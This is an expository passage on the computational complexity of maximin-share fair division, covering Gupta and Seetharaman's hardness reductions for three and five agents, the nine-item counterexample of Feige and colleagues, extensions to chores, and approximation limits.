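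A standard Δ₂ᵖ-complete problem is to decide whether the last variable of a logical formula is true in the satisfying assignment that makes the first variable true if possible, then the second if possible, and so on. An algorithm can find this assignment by asking the oracle whether the formula has a solution with the first variable true, fixing that variable accordingly, and repeating this for each later variable.

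The membership proof for MMS allocations has three steps:

1. Multiply each agent's values by a common denominator, so that they are integers. This multiplies her share by the same number and does not affect which allocations are fair to her.
2. Find each share by the binary search described earlier, with the oracle answering each question.
3. Ask whether some allocation gives every agent i at least the share found for her. This question is in NP, because the thresholds are now plain numbers and the allocation itself is a proof.

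With five agents who each value all the items together at 10²⁰, the binary searches take 65 questions per agent, so 326 questions are enough. At most nm more questions with the same thresholds would be enough to find an allocation by fixing one item at a time.

Searching for the sum of the shares reduces the number of questions. One partition per agent is enough to prove that the sum is at least s. Once the sum is known, the final question is whether there are partitions, one per agent, whose worst bundles add up to it, and an allocation that gives each agent at least the value of the worst bundle in her partition. No agent's worst bundle can be worth more than her share, so if the worst bundles add up to the sum of the shares, each is worth exactly its owner's share. In the example this takes 68 questions. If all the values are small, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm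 of the input length.

The proof also gives a practical method if an integer-programming solver replaces the oracle. With five agents, the solver runs one program per agent to compute the shares and a sixth to search for the allocation.

Lonc and Truszczynski studied items arranged in a graph, such as rooms along a corridor, where every bundle must be connected. The ordinary problem is the case in which all items are adjacent. If the items form a circle, each share can be computed in polynomial time, so an allocation is easy to check and deciding whether an MMS allocation exists is in NP. Three agents always have an MMS allocation of eight items on a circle, but may not have one of nine. On general graphs, Greco and Scarcello (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Maximin Share Allocations on Graphs* that finding an MMS allocation is complete for FΔ₂ᵖ, the counterpart of Δ₂ᵖ for problems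 that ask for an object instead of a yes or no. Gupta and Seetharaman point out that this holds even when all agents are identical.

### Nine items that no allocation divides fairly

For unrestricted bundles, deciding whether an MMS allocation exists was known to be in Δ₂ᵖ, but nobody had ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm. In 2026 Gupta and Seetharaman proved that the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, even for five agents. They also proved that it is weakly co-NP-hard for three agents, the smallest nontrivial case because an MMS allocation always exists for two.

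The three-agent proof starts from the nine-item instance of Feige and colleagues, in which each agent's maximin share is 40. In the table, goods a, b and c form the top row of the three-by-three grid, d, e and f the middle row, and g, h and i the bottom row.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 16 | 23 | 26 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 20 | 9 |
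| Agent 3 | 1 | 15 | 23 | 25 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 9 |
| Highest value | 1 | 16 | 23 | 26 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 9 |

Suppose some allocation gave every agent at least 40. Each bundle would then be worth at least 40 when measured by the highest values in the last row. The nine goods are worth 122 in total, so no bundle would be worth more than 42.

- If a bundle has only two goods, it must be {b, d}, worth 42, and the others are worth exactly 40 each. Good c then needs 17 more, which only e and g provide. The allocation is {b, d}, {c, e, g}, {a, f, h, i}, in which agents 1 and 2 both value every bundle except {b, d} at 39.
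- Otherwise every bundle has three goods. Good i needs two partners worth between 31 and 33 together, and only {g, h} and {c, f} qualify. Either bundle is worth 42, so the other two are worth exactly 40, and the partners of d are determined. The result is the partition into rows, in which agents 2 and 3 both need the bottom row, or the partition into columns, in which agents 1 and 3 both need the last column.

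In the instance of Feige and colleagues with three agents and nine items, every allocation gives some agent at most 39, although her maximin share is 40. They also proved that an MMS allocation always exists for n agents and at most n + 5 items, so every three-agent instance with eight items has one. With three agents and nine items, some allocation always gives each agent at least 39/40 of her maximin share. They reduced the possible counterexamples to a finite number of classes and solved a linear program for each.

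### The three-agent reduction

Gupta and Seetharaman combine these nine goods with three-way partition, the problem of deciding whether positive integers with total 3T can be divided into three groups that each sum to T. This problem is NP-hard by the argument given earlier for more than two bundles.

For each integer w, the reduction adds a good that every agent values at 121w. The weight of a bundle is the sum of the integers corresponding to its added goods. Each agent values the nine original goods at 120 in total, so she values one extra unit of weight more than all nine together.

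Suppose first that the integers split evenly. Each agent can add one group to each bundle of her own maximin partition of the nine goods, which makes three bundles worth 121T + 40. This is the average, so it is her share. Now take any allocation. If some agent's weight is at most T − 1, her bundle is worth at most

121(T − 1) + 120 = 121T − 1,

which is less than her share even if she has all nine original goods. If every agent has weight exactly T, each needs 40 from the nine goods, which is impossible. So no MMS allocation exists.

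Suppose instead that the integers do not split evenly. Let k be the largest weight that the lightest of three groups can have, so k is at most T − 1. Among the divisions whose lightest group weighs k, choose one with the fewest groups of weight k. It has one or two of them, because three would add up to less than 3T.

If there is one, one agent can receive that group and all nine original goods, and the other two agents can each receive one of the remaining groups. The first agent's bundle is worth 121k + 120. No agent's share is higher than this, because every partition of the goods has a bundle of weight at most k. The other two agents' bundles each have weight at least k + 1, so each is worth at least 121k + 121.

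If there are two light groups, let βᵢ be agent i's share when two agents divide the nine goods. Her share of all the goods is at most 121k + βᵢ, because every partition has a bundle worth at most that much to her. If some bundle has weight below k, it is worth less than 121k. Otherwise at least two bundles have weight exactly k, and the original goods in one of them are worth at most βᵢ. The allocation gives the two light groups to two agents, who divide the nine goods by cut-and-choose, so each gets at least 121k + βᵢ. The third agent's group has weight at least k + 1, so it is worth at least 121k + 121, which exceeds her share because βᵢ is at most 60.

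Three short lists show the three cases.

| Integers | Lightest group at best | Each agent's share | MMS allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 4, an even split | 524 | none |
| 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 3, in one group | 483 | {3} with all nine goods; {3, 1}; {3, 2} |
| 5, 2, 2 | 2, in two groups | 302 | {5}; {2} and {2}, each with part of the nine goods |

In the last case, agent 1 can split the nine goods into {a, c, d, f} and the rest, each worth 60 to her. Agent 2 values these two bundles at 58 and 62 and takes the second.

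An MMS allocation thus exists exactly when the integers cannot be split into two sets of equal sum. Since this reverses the answers to the partition problem, the result is co-NP-hardness rather than NP-hardness.

### The idea for five agents

The three-agent reduction depends on whether a puzzle has a solution, but a Δ₂ᵖ-hardness proof has to depend on the properties of the best solution. Gupta and Seetharaman use the fact that an agent's share is itself the result of an optimisation, so a reduction can build the value of the best solution into the share without computing that value.

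The puzzle is to divide 4q integers into q groups that each sum to T, given that at least one solution exists. Each possible placement of an integer in a group is worth a different power of 2 in points, so no two solutions have the same score. Deciding whether the highest-scoring solution puts the last integer in the last group is Δ₂ᵖ-hard, by a chain of reductions from the problem about satisfying assignments.

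The proof also adds a five-by-five grid with 19 goods, derived from the counterexample of Kurokawa and colleagues. All rows and columns have the same value, and the only ways to divide the grid's goods into five bundles of that value are by rows and by columns. The proof multiplies the grid's values by a factor large enough that the other goods cannot make up for a different division. It then makes small adjustments to distinguish the agents. Let τ be the common value of the rows and columns before these adjustments.

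- Two agents value every row at τ but four of the five columns at τ − 1, and have no use for the other goods. A division by columns cannot satisfy both, so an MMS allocation must divide the grid by rows.
- One agent will accept only the last row.
- One agent, the solver, gets a middle row, which is worth B less than her share of τ. She has to make up the difference from the puzzle goods, one for each way of placing an integer in a group.
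- One agent, the judge, can reach her share only with the first row.

Each puzzle good has a code number. The codes of a set S of these goods add up to a number c(S), which equals B exactly when S describes a solution. The solver values each good at its code, minus 1 if the good places the last integer anywhere except in the last group. If she takes S and the judge takes all the other puzzle goods, the judge's bundle is worth

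τ + K · (B − c(S)) + score(S),

where K is larger than any possible score.

The judge's share is τ plus the best score. To reach it, she divides the grid by columns, then adds the best solution to the first column and the remaining puzzle goods to the second, which becomes her worst bundle. In an actual allocation, the solver needs c(S) to be at least B, and the judge cannot reach her share if c(S) exceeds B, since she would lose K or more. So c(S) = B and S is a solution, and the judge's threshold requires it to be the best one. The solver then has exactly enough only if no good in S carries the penalty, meaning that the last integer is in the last group. An MMS allocation exists exactly when the best solution has this property. ChatGPT worked out the scaling factors and the adjustments to the grid.

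The scores in this construction are as large as 2^(4q²). Large numbers are unavoidable when the number of agents is fixed, because the table of loads also works for agents with different valuations. The table then records the value of each agent's bundle to her and decides the question in polynomial time if the values are small integers.

Ronald de Haan independently studied the same problem in *The Complexity of Exact MMS Allocations* (2026). The manuscript reports that the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete even with four agents who have three different valuations among them. For small values and any number of agents, it reports completeness for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of questions that need only logarithmically many calls to an NP oracle. This fits the search for the sum of the shares described above. The manuscript is preliminary, and according to Gupta and Seetharaman, de Haan has not finished verifying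 the results.

Gupta and Seetharaman's results carry over to chores. They add (n − 1)m worthless goods to a list of m, and turn each item into a chore that costs R + 1 minus its value, where R is the largest total value any agent assigns to the list. An agent with more than m of the nm chores exceeds her share, so every agent must take exactly m. Her cost is then m(R + 1) minus the value of the same items as goods, so the same allocations meet all the shares in both versions.

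### The best fraction for a particular list

If no MMS allocation exists, the group may want to find the largest fraction of their shares that all agents can receive at once. This fraction is at least 1 if and only if an MMS allocation exists, so computing it exactly is at least as hard as deciding existence. The remaining question is how well an algorithm can approximate it.

Gupta and Seetharaman rule out an FPTAS unless P = NP. The three-agent reduction does not show this because its integers may be very large. They therefore reduce from 3-Partition, which is hard even with small numbers, instead of the three-way partition problem. They also replace the nine goods with an instance of Feige and colleagues for n ≥ 4 agents, in which n − 2 agents share one valuation and two share another. (At least two agents must differ from the rest, because a single differing agent could pick first from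 the others' maximin partition and everyone would be satisfied.) Each agent's share is τ = n²(n − 2)² + n, and the factor 121 becomes L = nτ + 1.

If the integers have a 3-partition with target T, every share is LT + τ, and every allocation leaves some agent at least 1 short. The best fraction is then at most

1 − 1/(LT + τ).

If they have none, the best fraction is at least 1. With four agents and T = 20, τ is 68, L is 273 and the share is 5,528, so an algorithm with an error of 1/11,056 could distinguish the two cases. In general the share is LT + τ, which is polynomial in the length of the input, so an FPTAS would solve 3-Partition in polynomial time, as would an FPTAS for a single share.

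Gupta and Seetharaman leave open whether the best fraction has a PTAS. The algorithm of Lin and colleagues, which gives everyone in a large enough group 1 − ε of their share, seems to provide one if every fraction above 1 counts as 1. For smaller groups, the number of agents is bounded for each fixed ε, and a table of loads with rounded values approximates the best fraction to within ε in polynomial time. The bound grows so fast as ε shrinks that the scheme would be useless in practice, and the scheme does not conflict with the result on FPTASs. Without the cap at 1, it does not cover large groups whose members want different things and could all get far more than their shares, because the algorithm guarantees them only 1 − ε.
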